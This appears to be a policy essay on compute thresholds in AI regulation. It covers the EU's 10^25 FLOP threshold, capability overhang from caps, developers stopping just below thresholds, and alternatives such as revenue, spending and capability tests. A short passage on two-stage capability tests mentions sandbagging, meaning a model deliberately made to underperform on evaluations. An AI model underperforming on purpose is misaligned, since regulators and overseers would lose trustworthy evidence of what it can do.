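A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It scored 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and with their value of k, a model of 10^25 FLOP would have scored about 1.48 at the time. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data add about 0.3 points a year at fixed compute. At that rate, the score would be about 2.5 after three and a half years, level with OpenAI's o3, which was among the most capable models of 2025.

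This projection is quite uncertain. If progress at fixed compute adds only 0.1 points a year, the low end of the estimated range, the score would be about 1.8, which is higher than GPT-4's and similar to that of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. At 0.5 points a year, it would be 3.2, well above GPT-5's.

Matching the models of 2023 now takes far less than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach a certain level of capability, and MIRI finds that the compute needed to reach that level fell 8.6-fold a year up to July 2025. This is much slower than MIRI's headline rate, but over the 28 months from GPT-4's release, it would still have reduced the compute needed about 150-fold, from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23.

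The largest known training runs have grown from about twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold (GPT-4) to about 50 times the threshold (Grok 4). A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is more capable now than in 2023, but it is further behind the largest models in compute.

Whether a fixed threshold has become too high or too low depends on which models regulators want it to cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, regulators have to lower it. Erben and colleagues instead recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

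## Does stopping short store up capability that is released later?

A threshold that only adds duties can store up very little capability, because a developer with much to gain from a larger training run will go ahead and comply with the duties. A ban on training above a fixed amount of compute could store up far more. People disagree about whether that capability would arrive in a sudden jump once the ban ended, and nobody can check because no government has imposed such a ban.

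### What the overhang argument assumes

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), examines when a limit on training compute would lead to faster progress later. For a threshold to create an overhang and then release it in a jump, all of these must be true:

1. The developer has the chips, data and money for a larger run.
2. It holds back because of the threshold.
3. Methods and chips keep improving in the meantime.
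4. The threshold disappears, or stops mattering, all at once.
5. The developer can quickly turn the extra compute into a better model.

No evidence so far shows that the threshold holds back any particular developer. There is much clearer evidence that methods keep improving, and even a strict limit on compute might not stop that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many of them could still have been developed under various compute limits. It concludes that limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But a developer below a threshold uses better methods as they arrive, so this progress isn't stored up for later.

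Stein-Perlman doubts that a threshold would speed up research on methods by leading developers that can't scale up to look for other ways to improve. He thinks staff who plan larger runs can't easily switch to inventing better algorithms, and that developers would already have made faster progress on algorithms if they could.

Whether a rule would end suddenly depends on politics. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen: the rule expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a rival country has pulled ahead. If the rule is permanent and nobody can evade it, an overhang does no harm, since developers never get to use it.

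In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argues that governments seldom lift restrictions completely, because the coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to end, while the restricted industry has less money and influence. He cites experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, which scientists agreed to stop in 1974. A year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban.

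Compute rules have been less durable in the United States, where President Trump's administration dropped both the reporting order and the export controls on model weights. But neither rule stopped anyone from training a larger model, so ending them could not release much held-back capability.

On the last condition, Stein-Perlman describes two simple possibilities for a developer that may train larger models again. It could catch up to where it would have been, or it could resume at its old pace, so that a two-year pause leaves it two years behind for good. He expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each step, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

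### Which improvements does the threshold cause?

Suppose a developer wanted to train with 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP but stopped at 10^25. In the notch model, that is the largest run a developer would give up if the duties cost a tenth as much as a threshold-sized run. A year later, the EU repeals the rule. By then the developer can have improved its models in three ways:

- **A better model on the same budget.** If methods improve sixfold a year, 10^25 FLOP now achieves what 6 × 10^25 did a year ago.
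- **A better version of the old model.** The developer may have given it tools or let it think for longer.
- **A larger run.** The developer can now use the extra 0.73 × 10^25 FLOP it had held back.

Only the larger run releases capability that the threshold stored up. The other improvements would have happened without the rule, and developers far above the threshold get them too. Anyone who compared the developer's models before and after the repeal would see an improvement equivalent to about 10 times as much compute (6 × 1.73), but the rule would account for only the factor of 1.73.

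On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a year of better methods adds about 0.30 points, while the larger run adds 0.09 points (0.168 × ln 1.73).

Reinforcement learning can improve a model much more per operation than further pre-training. A developer that released a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and postponed its reinforcement learning to stay below 10^25 would therefore be storing up more capability than this calculation implies. But that would be bad planning, because the developer could have shortened pre-training instead and kept the more valuable stage. Developers would normally hold back the compute that improves the model least.

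### How long does the gap last?

Let T be the threshold and r × T the run the developer wanted. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of size T achieves what a run of T × g^t would have achieved at the start. The developer can therefore build the model it gave up, without crossing the threshold, once g^t = r. Solving for t gives

t = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

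Estimates of g vary widely, so the table uses four values, from 1.6 (better algorithms alone) to 10 (all improvements in training).

| Run the developer wanted | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 × T | 14 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 × T | 2.3 years | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 × T | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 15 months | 12 months |
| 50 × T | 8.3 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

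The same numbers imply that if the threshold were lifted, a developer that wants 1.73 times as much compute would gain all at once what it would otherwise have gained from four to six months of improvements in methods (with g between 3 and 6).

For as long as a developer holds back, it stays a few months behind where it would have been without the rule, because it would have applied the better methods to the larger run too. The table does not give the time it would need to catch up.

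If some methods work well only in very large runs, a developer held at T gains less each year than the formula assumes, and would gain more once it could train above T. This effect hardly matters for a gap of 1.73 but could be large for a gap of 50.

### Why extra duties store up little

Under the EU and Californian rules, a developer can always cross the threshold and comply, which limits how large the gap can grow. Once the training run it wants exceeds 1.73 times the threshold, complying costs less than holding back, so it crosses.

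The developer's training runs stay at 10^25 FLOP for a while and then jump to 1.73 × 10^25, rather than growing smoothly between the two, and this happens even if the threshold is never repealed. The pause lasts about four months if the compute the developer wants to use grows 4.5-fold a year, as it did at the leading developers until 2024, and nine or ten months if it only doubles each year.

These figures depend on what the duties cost. If they cost ten times The Future Society's estimate, developers might give up runs of up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and better methods would take 8 to 13 months to close the gap. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, duties that cost the same as in the first example would hold back only developers that wanted to use up to 1.21 times the threshold, and better methods would close the gap in one or two months.

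A cautious company might stay below 10^25 regardless of the cost, perhaps because it had no staff to handle the duties. If the size of the run it wanted doubled every year, after three years it would want a run eight times the threshold, and a repeal would then release capability equivalent to 14 to 23 months of better methods. But by then, if returns grow with the square root of compute, staying below the threshold would reduce its profit on each model by 3.3 times the price of a threshold-sized run. At $10 million to $30 million for such a run, the company would lose $33 million to $100 million per model, which is more than a large compliance team would cost.

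A developer with enough chips could close the gap quickly. On 10,000 H100s at half of peak speed, the missing 0.73 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 17 days. The same chips would need more than three years to go from 10^25 FLOP to 50 times that amount, so a developer of this size couldn't make a large jump quickly even if the EU abolished the threshold.

A developer that moved from 10^25 to 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP would still use about 29 times less compute than the largest known run. Its larger model might be dangerous because one more company could offer an existing capability a few months sooner, but it would not introduce new ones.

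### Proposals for binding caps

Several groups want governments to ban training above a certain amount of compute. A developer can't get permission to exceed a ban by paying compliance costs, so the gap between the compute it may use and the compute it wants to use can keep growing. If a ban held the leading developers at their current size for three years while the runs they wanted grew fourfold a year, they would want 64 times as much compute as the ban allowed. Lifting the ban would then release a gain in capability equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 years of improvements in training methods.

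The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. It is meant to prevent AI that is much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

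*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four such proposals, including the ones in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
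| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

Other proposals go lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, reports a threshold of 10^23 FLOP from Bilge and one of 10^21 from Miotti and Wasil. The latter comes from the draft *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision is a worldwide ban above a compute limit. The proposals thus differ by a factor of up to a million. Such a wide range is understandable because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, as MIRI acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake, so it chose a limit well below today's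 leading models.

A fixed limit permits better models every year as training methods improve, which is a problem for all these proposals. The largest known training run used 500 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If methods kept improving three- to sixfold a year, a developer could match that run without exceeding the limit after 3.5 to 5.7 years. *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, concludes that governments would probably need to restrict research as well to restrain AI for more than a few months.

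MIRI's treaty therefore bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors of monitored training runs would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the treaty. Developers could keep using older models, even those above the limit, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. The countries could also change the thresholds. MIRI expects the treaty to take one or two years to enter into force. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

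Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold rather than restrict research. A panel of experts would regularly test models on a broad set of tasks, and could lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Aguirre wants caps on the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, which would also restrict the gains from having models reason for longer.

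Lowering the limit keeps capability down but increases the overhang. To hold capability constant, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years if methods improve threefold a year, or to about 5 × 10^21 if they improve sixfold. The world's stock of chips would probably have grown in that time, so repealing the limit would free more compute and let developers apply three years of better methods to it. Restricting research avoids part of this problem by leaving fewer new methods to apply, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

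### Would lifting a cap cause a jump?

People who worry about overhang argue that safety researchers and the public need time with each generation of AI before the next. If a pause ended in a jump in capability, researchers and the public would have less time with the most capable models than if progress had been steady. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they face.

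A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the web forum LessWrong written in August 2023, estimated the size of the jump. The commenter imagines a three-year pause in which NVIDIA releases three generations of chips, each four times as fast as the last, so that a dollar buys 64 times as much computation. An equal gain from better methods brings the total to 4,096. The commenter also assumes that developers' budgets double each year, which multiplies the total by eight. The first run after the pause would then have about 32,000 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

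This figure is almost certainly far too high. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 2.7 in three years, not 64. And under a cap on large runs, developers would already have put the better methods into the models they were allowed to train, so the factor of 64 for methods would not be part of the jump. That leaves a jump of 2.7 × 8, or about 22, which is still equal to 1.7 to 2.8 years of better methods.

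The post author's more basic objection is that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress. Companies would invest less in designing chips and building factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these things also have to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to work through an overhang as they would have needed without a pause. The author thinks an overhang would do serious harm only if developers used it up within months, or a year at most.

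The commenter replied that NVIDIA also sells chips for video games and that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. Another commenter thought that a pause on only the largest models would leave about 90 percent of the problem, because most research and chip production would continue. The two commenters have the stronger argument, at least for a cap that applies only to large training runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small share of some developers' research compute, so a ban on the largest ones would remove only part of the demand for chips. A treaty like MIRI's, which would also restrict research and track every new AI chip, would probably reduce demand by much more.

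The economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the effect of a pause depends heavily on whether the stock of chips keeps growing. It considers a hypothetical period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a developer's compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a developer that pauses for a year ends the pause with four times as much.

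Suppose the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute spent on it, as in one of Gan's examples. If the developer then puts its usual half of its compute into making AI more capable, research runs twice as fast at each stage as it would have without the pause. Solving the equations gives about 11 months for the whole period instead of 18. The developer therefore makes up 7 of the 12 months and finishes only 5 months later than it would have without pausing. If weaker demand meant that compute only doubled during the pause, the period would take 14 months and the delay would be 8 months.

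Gan also points out that the developer does not have to hurry. With four times the compute, it can repeat the original 18-month schedule using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and devote the rest to safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, notes that safety research can continue while capability work stops. In this model, a pause leads to faster progress only if nothing restrains the developer afterwards.

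### Has it happened with other technologies?

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and where the technology then quickly returned to its old trend. He found no good example.

The closest example of stored capability being released later was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. No significant progress followed until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend, before stalling again. Progress in optical cables also paused and then recovered rapidly, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once.

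He also considers nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules made plants much more expensive to build. Its advocates hope looser rules would cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If they expected costs to catch up fully with where the old trend would have led by now, they would have to predict a fall by a factor of about a million.

In a LessWrong discussion of Heninger's post, *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as an example. The treaty limited warship building between the world wars, but aircraft kept improving while it was in force. After it lapsed, the US Navy went from the equivalent of about 7 large aircraft carriers to 61 by 1945. Heninger consulted a naval history blogger, who persuaded him that the data on fleet sizes were too poor to use. He added that the size of a navy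 depends mostly on the international situation. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have built many without any treaty.

The naval case offers a closer parallel to bunching. According to a passage the commenter quotes, the United States found ways to build better ships within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misstated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. AI developers could respond to a compute limit in any of these four ways.

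Heninger's search shows that rapid catch-up after a pause is rare, but so are long pauses imposed from outside. If there have been only a handful, the lack of a clear example is weak evidence of how often they lead to a jump. AI may also be unusual. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause. Heninger considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

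### What to look for

If the EU threshold were leading developers to store up capability, some would keep training just below 10^25 FLOP for several generations of models while their spending on chips kept rising. That pattern alone would not show that they were storing up capability, because a developer might be using the extra chips to serve customers or run experiments. Stronger evidence would be the same developer also training much larger models that it kept out of the EU, or much larger parent models that the EU does not count.

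Raising the threshold would provide the best test. If the Commission moved it to 10^26 FLOP, developers that had been holding back should release models trained with 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP within a few months, and fewer new models should be just below 10^25. Developers that don't offer models in the EU should show no such change. If those that do offer models there kept increasing their training compute at the usual rate, the old threshold had probably not been holding them back.

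Benchmark scores would be much less useful, because a release of stored capability equal to four to six months of better methods is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between successive models. Researchers would need the developers' compute figures.

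## Can thresholds be designed so that fewer developers stop short?

Lawmakers could discourage developers from stopping short by shrinking the jump in cost at the threshold or by making the duties harder to avoid for those who stay below it. Most people who propose changes want to catch risky models more accurately and say little about bunching, so its likely size has to be estimated with the notch model. Suppose returns grow with the square root of compute, and the duties cost 10 percent as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP. With a single threshold at 10^25 FLOP, developers that wanted to use between 10^25 and 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP would then stop below it. A better design should lower the upper end of that range.

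### Is compute worth using at all?

Companies and governments mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. There is more disagreement about whether training compute is a good way to identify it.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds as governments now use them are likely to fail. Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm, points out that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. (The gap in compute is smaller, because developers train small models on many more tokens per parameter.)

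She also doubts that anyone can say how much compute makes a model dangerous, partly because many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. Governments have never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for and misdescribes the existing rules. They think a threshold should only identify the models that developers and regulators need to examine more closely. The results of that examination should mostly determine what a developer has to do about the risks. A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early, which rules out capability tests and user numbers because both require a finished model.

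The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker would keep compute as one measure in a broader index of risk. Their remaining disagreement matters less when crossing a threshold triggers only light duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that if developers only have to register a model, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Regulators need to weigh costs and benefits much more carefully before restricting how companies release models.

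California's governor asked for expert advice after vetoing SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two. It concludes that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. It also says lawmakers should be able both to update the threshold and to replace compute with another measure.

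Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a stronger defence, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 has since weakened that argument, because it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

The EU's threshold is more than a filter, since developers above it must also reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler think the code of practice should tie these measures to the results of evaluations. That would also reduce bunching, because a developer just above the threshold would no longer automatically face the full cost of the duties.

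### Light duties first, heavy duties later

Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder measures should trigger cheaper duties, and that stricter duties should start at higher thresholds. Suppose the EU required only registration at 10^25 FLOP, costing 0.1 percent as much as a training run of that size, and moved all other duties to 10^26. Then only developers who wanted between 1 and 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP would stop below the lower threshold. Developers who wanted between 1 and 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP would stop below the higher one.

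If developers' planned training compute were spread evenly across powers of ten, fewer than half as many would stop short as with the single threshold. But nobody would have to evaluate models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Splitting the duties into equal steps works less well. If half the cost began at 10^25 and half at 3 × 10^25, developers that wanted 1 to 1.5 × 10^25 would stop at the first step, and those that wanted 3 to 3.8 × 10^25 would stop at the second. With the same even spread, about 18 percent more developers would stop short than with a single threshold. But each would give up less compute, so the total given up, measured in proportion to the runs they wanted, would fall by about a quarter.

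Duties that grew gradually with compute would turn the notch into a kink. If their cost rose steadily from nothing at 10^25 FLOP to the full amount at 4 × 10^25, each additional operation in that range would cost about 3 percent more. Only developers that would otherwise use between 10^25 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at the threshold, while those planning larger runs would cut their compute by about 6 percent. Evidence from Pakistan supports this, since bunching among wage earners disappeared when kinks replaced the notches in their tax schedule.

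Regulators could approximate such a scale by requiring more hours of testing or more independent testers for larger models. But they can't phase in duties that a developer either meets or doesn't, such as having a system for reporting serious incidents.

### Capability tests after the filter

Under a two-stage rule, crossing the compute threshold triggers tests, and only models that the tests find dangerous face the remaining duties. Suppose the tests cost 2 percent of the cost of a threshold-sized run, the other duties cost 8 percent, and the developer expects a 25 percent chance of having to meet them. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 percent, compared with 10 percent if all the duties applied at the threshold. The largest run it would give up to avoid the rule falls from 1.73 to 1.44 times the threshold.

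But the developer now has a reason to want its model to score badly. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose favourable tests or deliberately make a model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even honest testers find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in a question's wording can alter the result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a related problem. Laws that apply only once a model has shown dangerous properties reward developers for not looking for those properties. A compute filter avoids the worst of this by requiring every developer above it to test, but a developer that wants to find nothing can still test half-heartedly.

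Outside checks would help, but experts disagree about whether compute or capabilities are easier to verify. Heim and Koessler think compute is easier. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can repeat a capability test, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. The answer probably depends on whether the inspector has access to the data centre or to the model. Without any check, many companies may decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as evidence of this.

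Timing also limits this design. A regulator can't require a developer to secure a training run on the basis of tests that take place afterwards, so some precautions have to depend on compute or another measure known in advance.

### Designation below the threshold

If regulators can designate a model below the threshold and impose the duties on it, a developer gains less by stopping short. With a 20 percent chance of designation, the largest run a developer would give up to stay below the threshold falls from 1.73 to 1.65 times the threshold. With a 50 percent chance, it falls to 1.50 times.

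Designating models below the threshold works better if regulators choose their targets well. Developers that can make up for lost compute with better methods gain most from stopping short, and their models are the most likely to stand out in tests. If these developers expected designation, they would have little reason to keep their training runs below the threshold, while makers of ordinary models below it would have little to fear. Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU's panel of independent experts as a way to catch models that a fixed threshold misses.

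However, discretion makes the law less predictable, and using it requires skilled staff, while Hooker notes that governments have a severe shortage of employees with AI experience. Developers may also give less weight to a power that the Commission has not visibly used, so the first designation of a capable model below 10^25 FLOP could affect their plans more than the legal text has.

The criteria for designation can include their own thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Few providers would turn away customers to stay below that number, particularly since it is only one of several criteria.

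### Counting more of the work

Developers lose less by stopping short of a threshold if they can move work into computation that the rule doesn't count, so counting more of that computation would make stopping short less attractive.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and the training of teacher models used for distillation. It would also count repeated computations and discarded branches of development, because omitting them would let developers hide much of the process. It would exclude openly available resources. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, adjust the total for the compute saved by reusing or expanding a model, and account for inference compute.

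Heim and Koessler would instead count only pre-training compute. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and recalculating the total for every new version seemed a needless burden. This position is now harder to defend because a developer could hold pre-training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and put all its additional compute into reinforcement learning.

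Whether a model falls above or below the threshold can depend on which compute regulators count. The invented developer's model counts as 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU guidelines. It would count as 8.8 × 10^24 if regulators counted only pre-training, and as 12.8 × 10^24, above the 10^25 threshold, if they added the teacher model to the EU figure.

But counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total could impose the systemic-risk duties on small models with modest abilities. If a company distilled a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP into a small one that took 10^24 FLOP to train, the small model would count as 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trigger the duties.

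Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a definition would have to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computation used to run it count as training? If a regulated model produces a more efficient design, should the duties extend to new models that use it? They worry that US states would settle these questions differently, so that a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would have an incentive to exploit the unclear cases, so regulators would have to audit them.

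Inference compute is even harder to include. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the total would depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who lets it reason for hours.

### A threshold that moves

Hooker argues that fixed limits work for quantities whose distribution barely changes, such as birth weight, but not for those that change as fast as AI does. She would instead give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by several measures of risk. The EU already defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the threshold rises with incomes.

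If a threshold covered only the models ranked highest by compute, developers would find it harder to train just below the cutoff, because they couldn't know where it was until their rivals had released their models. They also wouldn't know whether to prepare for the duties. If the threshold covered a percentage of models, it would capture more of them as releases increased. The top tenth is 10 models out of 100 but 50 out of 500. A fixed number, such as the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues want to cover, avoids this increase.

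Heim and Koessler also mention placing the threshold a factor of ten below the largest training run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. The forecast that puts 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 also estimates that the number within a factor of ten of the largest run would stay at about 14 to 16 over the coming years. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not publish.

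There is disagreement over whether the threshold should rise at all. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering it. But better methods and cheaper chips also let more small developers reach a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may also have reason to raise it if they learn that models they now cover are harmless, or if society becomes better at coping with them.

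Whether the threshold is raised or lowered makes a large difference to bunching, because the same duties add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller run. The table holds the cost of the duties fixed at 10 percent of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of the duties, as a share of a run at the threshold | Largest run a developer would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100% | 4 × 10^24 (4 times the threshold) |
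| 10^25 | 10% | 1.73 × 10^25 (1.73 times) |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2% | 6.5 × 10^25 (1.3 times) |
| 10^26 | 1% | 1.21 × 10^26 (1.21 times) |

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency would therefore lead more developers to stop short unless regulators also made the duties cheaper.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes a definition based on capabilities. She wants Congress to direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write it with industry and update it regularly. This would end the incentive to trim compute, but it would bring back the problems of testing, including the difficulty of knowing before training which rules will apply.

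### Revenue tests

California and New York reserve their main duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Illinois now has a matching law, according to Maldonado, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would use the same definition nationally.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue based thresholds* that revenue separates small developers from large ones better than compute or training costs do, because small teams also build expensive models. The firm invests in start-ups, so it stands to gain if they are exempted.

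A revenue test also creates a notch, because a company with $499 million in revenue avoids duties that apply to one with $501 million. But a company usually has to give up more to stay below a revenue threshold than a compute threshold. Suppose a company makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and the duties would cost it $2 million a year. Staying at $500 million pays only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $504 million.

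A company with $550 million in revenue, 10 percent above a $500 million threshold, would have to forgo $25 million in profit to get down to it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 10 percent above a compute threshold, would lose only about $0.2 million to $0.7 million by stopping at 10^26, if a run of that size costs $100 million to $300 million. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the first company could forgo less profit by raising prices and losing its least profitable customers.

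A developer also has less control over its revenue than over its training compute, because revenue depends on what customers buy. Auditors check revenue for reasons unrelated to AI, and California counts the revenue of affiliates, so splitting up a company doesn't get it under the threshold. A company could still delay some invoices until January, which would postpone the duties by a year. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether AI developers do this. Banks and listed companies do cluster just below size thresholds, so a revenue test probably reduces the problem without eliminating it.

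If small companies are exempt, a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue could train one of the largest models in the world and avoid the main duties. California's law applies those duties only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue limits, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. A law that covered anyone above either limit would prevent this, but it would also cover large companies with unremarkable models.

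### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to base the rules on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to all of a covered company's relevant activities, whatever the size of each model.

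They argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. Regulators can approve each drug individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole institution. An AI company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or might link hundreds of small models into a system more capable than any of them. Rules about individual large models would cover neither danger.

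They also cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending test would have covered o1-mini if it covered OpenAI.

This design removes the reason to limit any particular training run, because a company above $1 billion gains nothing by keeping a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. However, it gives companies a reason to keep their research spending just below $1 billion. If the duties cost $10 million a year and returns also grow with the square root of research spending, companies that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and $1.21 billion would stay below the threshold. Few developers are likely to be in that range, and the leading ones are far above it.

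Companies near the limit could also dispute what counts toward it. The sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or exceeding typical human abilities, so a company might claim a more modest aim for part of its work.

Bommasani and colleagues consider general measures of company size a poor basis for AI rules. DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have few employees compared with other major companies. A large firm in another industry, however, could be covered just because it is experimenting with AI. This criticism applies most strongly to headcount and total revenue. A test based on AI spending would exclude the large firm, but it could still fail to cover a developer that builds a very capable model on a small budget.

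In Hyperdimensional, Ball objects that compute thresholds reward companies for economising. The same objection applies to a spending test, although a company would have to reduce its total research budget to benefit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending limit to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. The list of leading companies plausibly does change more slowly, but their budgets have grown so fast that a $1 billion limit may soon no longer distinguish them from other developers.

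### The dispute over 10^25

The EU has so far kept its threshold, despite pressure from France and Germany and requests from the industry to raise it. Some experts also support revising it, together with letting providers rebut the presumption that their model poses systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Commission has been hesitant to make a change in 2026.

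The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware ambiguous. Cheaper computation lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but does not make that model any more dangerous.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, about 53 models would no longer face an automatic presumption at the end of 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. Some of these would be more capable than the models legislators had in mind in 2023, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one to keep them covered.

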